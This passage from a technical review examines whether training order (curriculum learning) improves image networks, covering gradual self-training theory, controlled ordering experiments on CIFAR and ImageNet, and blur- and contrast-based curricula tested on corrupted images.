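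The loss of a deep network has many local minima, so the final weights could depend on the order of the training examples even without a penalty term. Saglietti and colleagues suspect that common choices of learning rate and training length remove most of this dependence, which would fit the small effects that Wu and colleagues found when they changed only the order.

### Newer theory, and the case of exceptions

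These analyses compare a few orders chosen in advance. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, instead used control theory to compute the best schedule for the same teacher-student model. With a fixed learning rate, the best order can be easy, then hard, then easy again. When the learning rate is adjusted along with the difficulty, easy-to-hard becomes optimal. In practice, a curriculum may therefore fail because the learning rate was wrong, or succeed partly because it compensates for a poor learning rate.

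Network size may also affect how much a curriculum helps. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves a benefit for a reasoning task, but also cites earlier theory in which the benefit shrank when the network had more weights than the task needed. Vision networks usually have far more weights than they need to fit their training data.

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the theory most relevant to rare cases. It proposes that a network starting from small weights first learns the rule that explains most of the data and suppresses features that the rule doesn't need. Those features then produce weak gradients, so the network has trouble learning exceptions that depend on them. Introducing exceptions gradually and in growing numbers should help restore the features.

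The task had eight kinds of cartoon bug, six that followed a one-feature rule and two that broke it. Each of 207 small networks trained on the same 240 trials as one human participant. In the curriculum, the share of exceptions rose from 0 to 50% over five blocks, while in the random order it stayed at 25%. Both orders showed each bug the same number of times. At the end, 51.4% of the curriculum networks followed both the rule and its exceptions, compared with 41.3% under random order and 29.2% when exceptions came mostly at the start. Among people, the figures were 65.3%, 44.4% and 19.4%. The curriculum networks' advantage on exceptions held in 34 of 35 combinations of learning rate and internal noise.

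This is a fairer test than most, but although the totals were equal, the curriculum's last block had twice as many exceptions as the last block in random order. The networks may therefore have done better because they had practised exceptions recently, not because they had started with the rule. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) also reports that easy-to-hard training does better on hard material than a fixed mixture with the same total exposure, but its schedules likewise end on mostly hard examples. Ending that way breaks the formal definition of a curriculum. A driving team might benefit from increasing the share of rare scenes near the end of training, whatever came first.

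### From speed to robustness

The theorems on convergence and the unmoved optimum are about weighting examples differently, not about removing detail from all of them. Neither mentions corrupted images, so they don't support claims about robust vision. *FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites both as background for training an image model on low-resolution pictures first. The low-resolution stage sped up training, while average accuracy on corrupted images stayed about the same, at 46.6% compared with 46.8% for a baseline that trained for longer.

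In a convex problem, easy-first training reaches the same solution faster, so it can't make that solution more robust. In a deep network, the order of examples could in principle lead to a solution that works better in fog, but none of these theorems shows that easy-first training does this. The clutter model offers the best argument for a gain in robustness, because a network that has learned to ignore backgrounds should lose less accuracy when backgrounds change. But Saglietti and colleagues tested the student network on the same kinds of data it had trained on, and in some settings the gain was largest at intermediate difficulty, not on the hardest examples.

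### Gradual self-training

The order of training has a clearer role when a team has labels for only the easiest condition, such as clear weather, and unlabelled images of everything else. In self-training, a model labels new images and a new model trains on these pseudo-labels. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) analyses self-training in stages, where the model adapts to each condition before it labels the next.

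Suppose a model separates road surface from lane paint by brightness alone. In clear weather, road has a brightness of 20 and paint 40, so the model puts its threshold midway, at 30. Each step into worse weather raises both brightness values by 8.

| Step | Road | Paint | Threshold used for labelling | Threshold after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | None (true labels) | 30 |
| 1 | 28 | 48 | 30 | 38 |
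| 2 | 36 | 56 | 38 | 46 |
| 3 | 44 | 64 | 46 | 54 |

Every pseudo-label is right when the model trains on each step in order. If it jumps straight from step 0 to step 3, its threshold of 30 labels everything as paint, and retraining on those labels can't correct the mistake. The steps must also be smaller than the margin, the gap of 10 between the threshold and each class. With steps of 12, the method would fail at the first step because road would reach 32, above the threshold.

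The retraining has to move the threshold back to the middle. At step 1 the old threshold of 30 already fits all the pseudo-labels, so nothing moves it unless regularization techniques push the model towards a wide margin. When Kumar and colleagues switched off regularization on images of handwritten digits that gradually rotate, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 45.8%.

Their error bound for linear models says that after T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

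β^(T+1) × [α₀ + (4BR + √(2 ln(2T/δ)))/√n], where β = 2/(1 − ρR).

Here α₀ is the loss in the starting condition, n is the number of unlabelled examples per step, B limits the typical size of the inputs, ρ is the furthest any example moves in one step, and 1/R is the margin. The bound holds only if ρ is smaller than the margin, the class proportions stay the same, and some good classifier exists in every condition. Dense fog can violate the last requirement for distant objects.

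In the brightness example, ρR = 8/10 and β = 10, so over three steps the bound multiplies the starting loss by 10,000. Smaller steps don't solve this, because β is never below 2 and more steps are needed. The bound's pessimism is partly justified, since Kumar and colleagues construct cases where the loss grows exponentially even with unlimited unlabelled data. But they also prove that if each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, the shifts are small and the first classifier is good enough, unlimited unlabelled data keeps the classifier optimal at every step.

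Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, derived a bound in which errors add up instead of multiplying:

ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT)),

where ε₀ is the starting error and Δ is the average distance between neighbouring conditions. It implies that there is a best number of steps and that the path should be as short as possible. However, another of their results limits the error of a model that never adapts to ε₀ plus a multiple of the direct distance from start to finish, which can't exceed the path length TΔ. So, up to constants, the new bound doesn't show that adapting is better than doing nothing.

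The experiments by Kumar and colleagues show this, and they control for order by including a method that pools all the unlabelled images and ignores their sequence. The images were digits rotated by up to 60 degrees and American school portraits from 1905 to 1973, which the model classified by gender.

| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final condition only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
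| Self-training on all unlabelled images, pooled | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training, in order | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The images themselves have to change gradually. In another run, Kumar and colleagues replaced the intermediate rotations with mixtures of upright and fully rotated digits, raising the share of rotated digits by 5 percentage points at each step. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as going directly to the fully rotated digits. By analogy, a team adapting a model to dense fog would need images of light and medium fog, rather than a growing share of dense-fog images among clear ones. By the same reasoning, dusk images would help a model adapt from day to night. But if the team has reliable labels for dense fog, it can train on those images directly, and this argument gives no reason to prefer one order over another.

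## Experiments that change only the order of examples

Wu and colleagues ran what is probably the largest image experiment that varies only the point in training at which each example becomes available. They trained more than 25,000 networks on four datasets.

### The design

In their main runs, Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs in 100 classes. Each run trained on 45,000 images for 35,200 steps, or about 100 epochs. They used another 5,000 images to choose the best settings and stopping point. They ranked the images by consistency score and combined 180 pacing functions with three orders (easy-first, hard-first and random). With three random seeds per combination, they did 1,620 curriculum runs per dataset.

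The random curriculum is the decisive control because its training set also starts small and grows, and the only difference is that it adds images in random order instead of ranking them by difficulty. Hard-first training can't replace it as a control, because starting on the hardest images may harm the model, and that alone could explain why easy-first training does better.

The baseline also has to account for the size of the search. If the accuracy of identical runs has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, averages of three runs have a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, and the best of 180 such averages should be nearly half a point above the true mean even if pacing has no effect. Wu and colleagues therefore used the best of 180 three-run averages from their 540 standard runs as one baseline, alongside the overall mean and the mean of the three best single runs.

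In all three orders, many pacing functions beat the overall mean, but none significantly beat standard training once the baseline accounted for the size of the search. A random order produced the best average on CIFAR-10 and the best single run on CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues also found no significant benefit on FOOD101, whose 75,000 training photographs of food are larger than the CIFAR images.

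### Networks already learn easy images first

One likely reason is that standard training already produces a curriculum. Wu and colleagues recorded when each CIFAR-10 image was learned under 142 combinations of network and training method. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, all learned the images in much the same order, while simpler fully connected networks learned them in a noticeably different one.

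Easy-first and random curricula left the order in which the network learned images largely unchanged, but hard-first training made it learn difficult images sooner. An easy-first schedule therefore mostly reinforces the order the network would have followed anyway. Rohde and Plaut had offered a similar explanation for language networks in 1997.

### Short training and wrong labels

Easy-first training helped when Wu and colleagues cut the training time drastically. It was no better than standard training at 17,600 steps (about 50 epochs), but it was better at 1,760 steps (five epochs), and its advantage was larger at 352 steps (one epoch). The learning rate fell to zero by the end of each run, so these were complete short runs, not snapshots of long ones. Easy-first training also outperformed standard training on FOOD101 when training was limited to five epochs.

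The random curriculum also beat standard training at 352 steps, so part of the gain came from repeating a small set of images, whatever their difficulty, and only the rest came from the ranking. The result fits the theorems about faster learning. It matters to teams that can train only briefly, but it gives no reason to expect that a curriculum would improve a model trained for longer.

The other exception was mislabelled data. Wu and colleagues scrambled the labels of 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the CIFAR-100 training images, recalculated the difficulty scores, and repeated the search. Easy-first training beat standard training and both other orders by a wide margin at every noise level. A random label is hard to predict from the rest of the data, so mislabelled images tend to rank among the hardest.

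At 20% and 60% label noise, the best schedules never used the mislabelled images. With 20% noise, for example, a step function with b = 0.8 and a = 1.6 trains on only the easiest 80% of images throughout. This is standard training on a cleaned dataset, with no increase in difficulty. The search included no equivalent schedule for 40% noise because it didn't test a starting fraction of 0.6. Easy-first training still performed best there, so an approximate filter may be enough.

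A random curriculum can't separate the effect of filtering from that of ordering, because it leaves out correct and incorrect labels alike. The right control would train on exactly the images that the curriculum used, but in shuffled order. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports that comparison for language-model pretraining. Training on the selected data in shuffled order beat random training on the full data, which suggests that filtering helps, but training on the selected data in curriculum order did better still. However, the cut-off was the point where the ordered run had scored best, which favours that run.

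Wu and colleagues also tested naturally occurring label errors, using FOOD101N, a set of 310,000 food photographs. Easy-first training again performed best, although this test used one seed and a smaller search of 72 pacing functions. Real errors are more like those in driving or medical datasets than artificial ones are, but discarding an unusual image does far less harm when the subject is food.

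### Why Hacohen and Weinshall found a gain

Hacohen and Weinshall had included both random and hard-first controls a year earlier, and found that networks trained easy-first learned faster and ended up more accurate. Their main test used five kinds of small mammal from CIFAR-100, with 2,500 training images, 500 test images and a network with eight convolutional layers. Over 50 repetitions, the random curriculum scored about the same as standard training and easy-first scored significantly higher, so the ranking seemed to matter in this setting.

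Every repetition used the same 500 test images, so the error bars reflect chance variation in training but not in the choice of test images. Similar results on three other groups of CIFAR-100 classes make a chance result less likely. Easy-first training also did better on the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on seven kinds of cat from ImageNet. The gain was smaller with VGG, a larger standard network.

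Hacohen and Weinshall tried to make sure that unequal tuning did not explain their results. They point out that a small early training set acts like a higher learning rate, and that an arbitrary choice of learning rate may have distorted the earlier experiments by Weinshall and colleagues. In the tests with the small network, they tuned the learning rate separately for each condition and searched more finely for standard training, so that each condition had about the same number of attempts. For VGG on CIFAR-10, they repeated standard training as many times as they had tried curriculum settings, and kept the best result.

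The results probably differ because of the experimental setting. Wu and colleagues used a much deeper network and 18 times as many training images as the mammal test. They also flipped images at random during training, while the VGG runs by Hacohen and Weinshall used no augmentation. The scores came from different sources too. Hacohen and Weinshall mostly ranked images with a network trained on ImageNet, so the order carried information from a far larger dataset. This can't fully explain the difference, because scores from the small network itself worked about as well on the mammals.

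Hacohen and Weinshall found larger gains on harder tasks, where standard training did worse. This is consistent with the short-training result, and both may occur because a curriculum helps when a network is still well short of what it could achieve. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is a guess.

The mammal test also included self-paced learning, which ranks images by the network's current loss. This lowered accuracy throughout training, most near the start. Difficulty rankings from a half-trained network and a fully trained one are evidently not interchangeable.

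### Later tests with a pacing control

*Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026) gives CIFAR-10 results for two networks and two learning-rate schedules. Its pacing-only control grows the training set in stages without using the difficulty ranking.

| Network and learning-rate schedule | Standard | Pacing only | Easy-first | Hard-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, cosine | 89.20% | 84.44% | 86.13% | 79.94% |
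| ResNet-18, stage-cosine | 88.30% | 87.30% | 87.53% | 86.43% |
| VGG-16, cosine | 89.57% | 88.05% | 87.86% | 87.18% |
| VGG-16, stage-cosine | 89.48% | 89.01% | 88.75% | 88.64% |

Standard training has the highest accuracy in every row. In the first row, restricting the early data lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, and ranking the images recovered 1.7 of them. On VGG-16, ranking recovered nothing. A study that compared only easy-first with hard-first on ResNet-18 would have found a six-point gap and might have reported it as strong evidence for curricula. Changing the learning-rate schedule moved hard-first accuracy by 6.5 points, so the schedule mattered about as much as the order.

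*Does the Definition of Difficulty Matter?* (Rampp, Milling and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in 264 CIFAR-10 runs. On average, easy-first order beat random order, which beat hard-first. Order made more difference in slow schedules, which spent longer on a small part of the data, but these also fell furthest below standard training, so there is little reason to use them. Only easy-first order with the fastest pacing function slightly outperformed standard training on both CIFAR-10 and a set of city sound recordings.

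The best easy-first setting on CIFAR-10 reached 84.4% accuracy, while 15 standard runs averaged 83.4% and the best of them reached 83.9%. The easy-first setting was selected from 40 combinations, and Rampp and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the comparison. Even taken at face value, the gain is small compared with that from starting with weights trained on ImageNet, which brought the same type of network to 93.6%.

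### How stable the difficulty scores are

Rampp and colleagues also trained reference models that differed only in their random seed and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings by final loss had an average correlation of 0.51. A team that retrained its reference model with a new seed could therefore get a substantially different curriculum from the same driving images.

Some scores looked more consistent across seeds than they were. Prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer for an image settles, had a correlation of 0.79 between seeds. But a single run produced only 20 distinct values, and 21,135 of the 50,000 images had the same value. Tied images kept their dataset order, so two rankings could agree on the order of thousands of images without any information about which were harder.

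Averaging the scores from several seeds made the rankings more consistent. This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues, who averaged learned epochs over five seeds, found stronger agreement. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, 2024) also lists the number of runs among the choices that can make scores more consistent. Rampp and colleagues found that more consistent rankings went with better curriculum results on CIFAR-10. They found almost no relation on the sound recordings, so unreliable rankings can't be the only reason curricula disappoint.

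### Showing each image once

Most of these experiments don't equalize how often the network sees each image. Mignacco and Mori did so by making a single pass through CIFAR-10. They placed a second panel beside every photograph. The panel was black for 25,000 easy images and contained a distraction for 25,000 hard ones. Every schedule used the same images with the same panels.

Pure easy-first and pure hard-first orders gave the highest error. The best schedule began with easy images for 35% of training, then went through all the hard ones, and finished with the remaining 15% of easy images. The paper's theory had recommended this easy-hard-easy order for a fixed learning rate. So order can matter by itself, at least in a single pass with artificial clutter, but easy-to-hard isn't necessarily the best order.

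Controlled studies of language models have also found that no order consistently performs best. These studies include *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) and *Curriculum Learning as Transport*.

### CurBench and the best of 15 methods

*CurBench* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 15 curriculum methods on image, text and graph data, gives more favourable results. The image results below are for ResNet-18, with accuracy under standard training to the left of each arrow and under the best curriculum method to the right. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet.

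| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.3% → 92.9% | 70.0% → 71.3% | 51.4% → 53.6% |
| 40% of labels randomized | 82.8% → 86.9% | 52.1% → 58.6% | 39.4% → 43.6% |
| Unbalanced classes | 75.5% → 76.4% | 42.6% → 43.5% | 28.8% → 30.8% |

Each comparison is between the best of 15 methods and a single baseline, with five runs for each. Choosing the best method after the fact exaggerates the gain, especially when results vary a lot between runs. LeNet, a much smaller network, improved from 69.95% to 70.43% on unaltered CIFAR-10, but its baseline runs had a standard deviation of 1.00 points. If all 15 methods were useless and equally noisy, the best would still beat the baseline by almost 0.8 points on average. ResNet-18 varied far less on the same data, so selection alone is unlikely to explain its gain of 0.55 points.

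That gain still can't be attributed to order, because many of the methods change the weight of each image in the loss, one filters the information that passes through the network, and none of the 15 methods is a random curriculum.

The largest gains came when labels were wrong, as in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, but some methods used information that a real project might lack. One method did well at every noise level, and it ranked images with a teacher network trained on the clean version of the dataset. A hospital with clean labels for its own data would not need this method. Self-paced learning, which does not use such a teacher, did relatively poorly.

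In the unbalanced sets, the largest class had 50 times as many images as the smallest. These sets are the closest CurBench comes to the problem of rare objects, and the gains for ResNet-18 were between one and two points. Zhou and colleagues say the benefit was modest because most curriculum methods rate individual images as easy or hard without accounting for which classes have few examples.

### What ordinary accuracy leaves out

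Almost all of these image experiments use photographs of 64 by 64 pixels or smaller, and all assign one label to each image. None involves finding a pedestrian in a street or outlining a tumour. The test images also resemble the training images, so the experiments measure clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues warn against generalizing to tasks and training conditions unlike their own.

A null result on average accuracy doesn't rule out an effect on difficult cases. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* tested a smooth easy-to-hard schedule on synthetic tasks. With a medium training budget, the schedule raised average accuracy only from 79.2% to 79.7%, but it raised accuracy on the hardest level from 66.1% to 72.1%. Reporting only the average in a vision study would hide most of a gain like this.

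Some evidence also suggests that order affects which images a network gets wrong. Rampp and colleagues averaged the predictions of several networks, which works best when the networks make different mistakes. Groups of two, three or four networks that included a curriculum-trained one tended to beat groups of the same size with only standard networks. The effect could help or harm safety, depending on which mistakes disappear and which replace them. It is also modest, since the best CIFAR-10 result came from combining only standard networks.

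No study appears to have repeated the full design, with a random curriculum and a baseline matched for the number of attempts, on corrupted or shifted test images. The closest is *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025), which tests several curriculum strategies on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its best combination reached 76.0% on corrupted CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, but included sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. This method improved robustness under every curriculum strategy tested, so the 76.0% doesn't measure how much the order contributed. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* compares a schedule with its reverse on corrupted images, but the schedule changes how blurred the images are rather than which ones the network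 sees.

The missing experiment, scoring the trained networks on corrupted test sets, would add little computing to a search like the one by Wu and colleagues. The test sets already exist, and scoring a trained network on them takes far less computing than training it.

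## Tests on corrupted images

Most curricula that researchers have tested on corrupted images change how much detail each training image contains, without changing which images are used. Three methods from 2025 start with blurred, low-contrast or shrunken images and progress to sharp ones. The fair baseline for such a schedule is training on the same mixture of images in random order.

The CIFAR-10-C benchmark applies the 15 types of corruption in ImageNet-C to the CIFAR-10 test images. These fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression.

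The benchmark's 15 kinds of corruption are not independent tests. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, checked whether training on one kind of corruption makes a network robust to another, and used the results to sort 40 kinds into six categories. Across 21 models, robustness to two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for two from different categories. Blurs form one category, so a network trained on any blur is likely to have an advantage on the benchmark's blurs, even if it did not train on those exact blurs.

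### The Visual Acuity Curriculum

Newborns see poorly, and their eyesight sharpens over the first few years. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues imitate this with a training schedule called the Visual Acuity Curriculum. They use Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and a larger σ spreads the average over a wider area. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, they train for 13 epochs at σ = 2, then 27 at σ = 1, then 160 on sharp images.

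However, the later stages also bring back earlier blur levels. Raj and colleagues had noticed that networks quickly got worse at blurred images once training moved on to sharp ones, so they added a replay rule. In stage k, the chance that an image gets the blur level of stage j is

p_j = n_j / (n₁ + … + n_k),

where n_j is the number of epochs in stage j. This gives the following mixtures:

| Epochs | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | Sharp |
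|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 14–40 | 32.5% | 67.5% | 0% |
| 41–200 | 6.5% | 13.5% | 80% |

The method blurs 20% of the images in the last 160 epochs and 36% over the whole run. It combines a curriculum with ordinary blur augmentation, so its results could come from either.

In the main results below, each arrow runs from the figure for standard training to the figure for the curriculum. Corruption error here is a plain average, without division by AlexNet's errors. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

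| Dataset and network | Clean error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.24% → 6.92% | 25.03% → 18.78% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 6.55% → 10.37% | 28.67% → 20.37% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt | 7.07% → 7.66% | 17.00% → 16.39% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 13.12% → 15.24% | 53.66% → 49.23% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 10.96% → 15.98% | 51.86% → 49.03% |

Corruption error fell and clean error rose in every comparison. The trade-off was good for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but poor for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, which made five more mistakes per 100 clean images and only three fewer per 100 corrupted ones. ConvNeXt, the most modern network in the table, improved very little on corrupted images. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages of three runs, while the ImageNet-100 figures come from one run each.

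On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the curriculum made the network more robust to noise, snow, frost and several blurs, but less robust to changes in brightness and contrast. Such changes are common in driving, for example when a car enters a tunnel or faces a low sun.

### Is it the schedule or the blur?

Raj and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several alternative schedules:

| Training | Clean error | Corruption error |
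|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.43% | 24.60% |
| Visual Acuity Curriculum | 6.63% | 17.58% |
| 20% of images blurred throughout | 6.18% | 18.02% |
| 20 epochs of blur, then only sharp images | 20.21% | 23.52% |
| Share of blurred images falls gradually | 6.33% | 20.28% |
| Inverse: sharp first, then increasing blur | 14.95% | 35.98% |

Blurring a constant 20% of images, with no schedule, lowers corruption error by 6.58 points (third row), and the curriculum lowers it by 7.02. Raj and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.44 points to starting with only blurred images. But their figures for the curriculum, with the same network and dataset, are 18.78% in the main results and 17.58% here. This 1.20-point difference is nearly three times the 0.44 points, so the comparison can't establish that the schedule helps.

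The constant-blur run also isn't an exact match for the curriculum, which blurs 36% of its images and uses two levels of blur. A closer control would blur about 16% of images at σ = 2 and 20% at σ = 1, leave 64% sharp, and present them in random order from the first step. It might do better or worse than the constant 20% run.

The fourth row comes closest to testing early blur by itself. Without replay, corruption error was only about a point lower than with standard training, and clean error nearly quadrupled. Raj and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, but a network that forgets blurred images shouldn't do badly on sharp ones after training on them for 180 epochs. The result is strange enough to need replication, but if it holds up, it suggests that most of the gain in robustness comes from blurred images in the later epochs.

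The inverse schedule changes the amount of blur as well as its order, so its poor results do not isolate the effect of order, though Raj and colleagues use them to argue that blur should come early. The schedule runs for 13 epochs on sharp images, 27 at σ = 1 and 160 at σ = 2. If the replay rule applies, 84% of its images are blurred, compared with 36% for the curriculum. A network that trains mostly on blurred images will do badly on sharp ones whatever the order. To reverse only the order, the schedule would need to start with 160 sharp epochs and end with 27 at σ = 1 and 13 at σ = 2.

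The length of the early phase has a similar problem, because under the replay rule a longer early phase also means more blurred images later in training. Extending the phase from 5% to 40% of training lowered corruption error from 19% to 17.3% but raised clean error to 9.02%. At the 5% setting, fewer than 10% of all training images are blurred, yet this setting already achieves most of the improvement over standard training. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) found a similar effect without a curriculum. Networks trained only on sharp images correctly classified about 20% of strongly blurred test images, and adding 10 to 20% of blurred images to the training set raised this to more than 80%.

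The blur seems to help even when combined with other augmentation. RandAugment, which applies random combinations of standard image alterations, had a clean error of only 4.97% and a corruption error of 18.77% on its own. Adding the curriculum lowered the corruption error to 14.59%. Raj and colleagues didn't combine RandAugment with constant blur, so the four-point gain could come from the blur itself or from the way the curriculum schedules it.

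### Smoothing inside the network

Sinha, Garg and Larochelle (2020), in *Curriculum by Smoothing*, had earlier applied blur inside the network. Each layer of a convolutional network produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show where in the image a pattern appears. In an untrained network, these maps are very noisy. Sinha and colleagues smooth every map with a Gaussian filter. They start at σ = 1 and reduce σ by 10% every five epochs, so that finer detail gets through as the network improves.

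Smoothing that fades during training raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.1% to 90.2% over five runs, but that baseline is weak. When Raj and colleagues used their own version of ResNet-18, standard training reached 94.6% and smoothing reached 94.2%. Smoothing also raised corruption error from 24.60% to 27.87%. In the original experiment, it may mainly have compensated for a training setup that was far from its best. The schedule never brings the smoothing back, so this is another case in which early blur without replay didn't produce robustness to corruption.

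### A visual diet based on childhood

Infants differ from adults in contrast sensitivity and colour vision as well as sharpness. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, 2025) gathered measurements of all three from birth to age 25, fitted a curve to each, and degraded the training images to match a simulated age. In their balanced version, each epoch represents two months of development.

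For sharpness, the amount of blur is

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100x),

where w is the width of the image in pixels and x is visual acuity, with 1 for normal adult sight. In an image 224 pixels wide, a newborn's acuity of 20/600 gives a σ of about 9, and an acuity of 20/40 gives about 0.6. For colour, the program mixes the image with a grey copy of itself and gradually increases the share of colour from 0 to 100%.

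The contrast step is less familiar. A Fourier transform splits the image into wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine texture, and the program deletes every pattern whose power is below

T = P_max × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1).

Here P_max is the power of the strongest pattern, t is the simulated age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age as a fraction of its peak. The balanced version uses β = 0.0001 and λ = 150. If C is close to 0 at birth, any pattern with power below about one ten-thousandth of P_max disappears. The threshold falls to zero as C approaches 1. Unlike blur, this step removes faint patterns whether they are coarse or fine.

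Lu and colleagues were mainly interested in shape bias. They measured it with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. Shape bias is the fraction of pictures a model classifies by shape, out of those it classifies by either shape or texture. Adults score about 0.96. On a dataset of 1.5 million images, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 0.34. One trained with the balanced diet scored 0.83, but its clean accuracy was 4.3 points lower. A milder diet gave 0.70 and raised clean accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%, so some early degradation need not reduce clean accuracy.

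Lu and colleagues tested 16 kinds of degradation at five strengths, with three runs per method. At the high strengths, the network trained on the balanced mix of images was about twice as accurate as the baseline on images with noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images with quality defects such as compression or missing pixels. The baseline had trained with random blur, greyscale and brightness changes, so it was harder to beat than the standard training used by Raj and colleagues, but it had never trained on images with the faint patterns removed.

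Contrast mattered most of the three changes. When Lu and colleagues trained networks on one or two changes at a time, contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, blur alone 0.41, and blur with colour 0.44. Contrast also helped against most corruptions, while blur and colour helped with some blurs and with JPEG compression but did little against noise or weather. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap in shape bias between contrast and blur is wide. Most earlier studies of this kind concentrated on blur, which may be one of the less useful things to vary.

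Lu and colleagues also ran a control that most blur studies lack. They shuffled the same values for sharpness, contrast and colour in time, so that a newborn's view might come late in training and an adult's view early. Across three runs of each version, the chronological one had the higher shape bias after the first 20 simulated months. This is good evidence that order affects whether a network classifies by shape or by texture. The comparison is complicated by how training ends, because the chronological version finishes on images much like the sharp test pictures, while the shuffled version can still include badly degraded ones near the end.

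However, Lu and colleagues report only shape bias for the shuffled control, not accuracy on corrupted images, so their large robustness gains could come entirely from the degraded images rather than their order. Shape bias also can't substitute for a measure of robustness. Lu and colleagues found that a network trained on artificially restyled pictures, which is among the most shape-biased by this measure, recognized only 14% of abstract shapes hidden in scenes, against 36% for the network with the strongest version of the diet. Its high shape bias didn't bring a high score on another test of shape perception, and corruption tests have even less in common with the shape-bias measure.

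### FastDINOv2

The third method, FastDINOv2, is meant mainly to save computation. It modifies DINOv2, which trains a vision network without labels by rewarding it for giving similar outputs for different crops of the same image. Zhang and colleagues shrink the crops for the first 75% of training, so the larger ones are 112 pixels wide, then switch to the full 224 pixels and restart the optimizer. To test the network, they freeze it, train a simple classifier on top of it with clean images, and measure accuracy on corrupted ones.

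On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the results were:

| Training | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DINOv2 | 200 | 73.46% | 39.29% |
| Standard DINOv2 | 250 | 78.60% | 46.84% |
| Small images first | 200 | 78.42% | 46.60% |
| Standard with noise patching | 200 | 74.05% | 44.93% |
| Small images first, with noise patching | 200 | 78.4% | 52.88% |

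After equal epochs, the network trained with the curriculum was over seven points more accurate on corrupted images than the baseline, but the baseline matched it on both corrupted and clean images after 50 more epochs. Small images therefore sped up learning, as easy-first order did in short training runs, but did not make the network more robust than others with the same accuracy on clean images. Training with the curriculum took 13.9 hours on one processor, compared with 24 hours for the 250-epoch baseline.

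The larger gain comes from noise patching, which covers a random square of each training image with Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues' curriculum uses it only in the full-resolution stage. It added 6.3 points with the curriculum and 5.6 with standard training, so its effect hardly depends on whether training starts with small images.

The combined method's improvement over the 250-epoch baseline was mostly on noisy images, because the network had trained on Gaussian noise. Four of the 19 kinds of corruption in the test set are kinds of noise. The method gained between 21 and 28 points on each of those four, which account for about 85% of its total improvement. On the other 15 kinds, the average gain was about one point.

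On the full ImageNet with a larger network, even this advantage disappeared. FastDINOv2 with noise patching had an error of 56.7% on ImageNet-C, compared with 56.5% for standard training, and its clean accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 77.8%. Training took 10.3 days instead of 16.6. A team short of computing power might well accept the lower clean accuracy in return for similar robustness and faster training.

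### From denoised images to noisy ones

*Ditch the Denoiser* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different Lu from the visual diet study), which shares two authors with FastDINOv2, presents a curriculum for data that is noisy to begin with, such as some medical scans. The researchers added heavy noise to ImageNet pictures and trained a program to remove it. They then trained DINOv2 on the cleaned-up pictures first and the noisy ones second, so this curriculum does start with the easier material.

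On a 100-class dataset with strong Gaussian noise, a network trained only on noisy images reached 55.4% accuracy after 200 epochs. A network trained with a curriculum of 140 epochs on cleaned images and 60 on noisy ones reached 68.1%. With 1,000 epochs, the figures were 71.6% and 73.6%, so the curriculum's advantage shrank from 12.7 points to 2.0. On the full ImageNet, its advantage was 0.2 points after 100 epochs at the same noise setting, and 2.5 points when the noise was much stronger.

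These tests mostly used the same noise as the training images, so they measure how well a network learns from noisy data, not how well it handles unexpected corruption. The curriculum also used a separately trained denoiser. The main comparisons don't include a run that mixed denoised and noisy images from the start, which would show whether the order of the images contributed anything.

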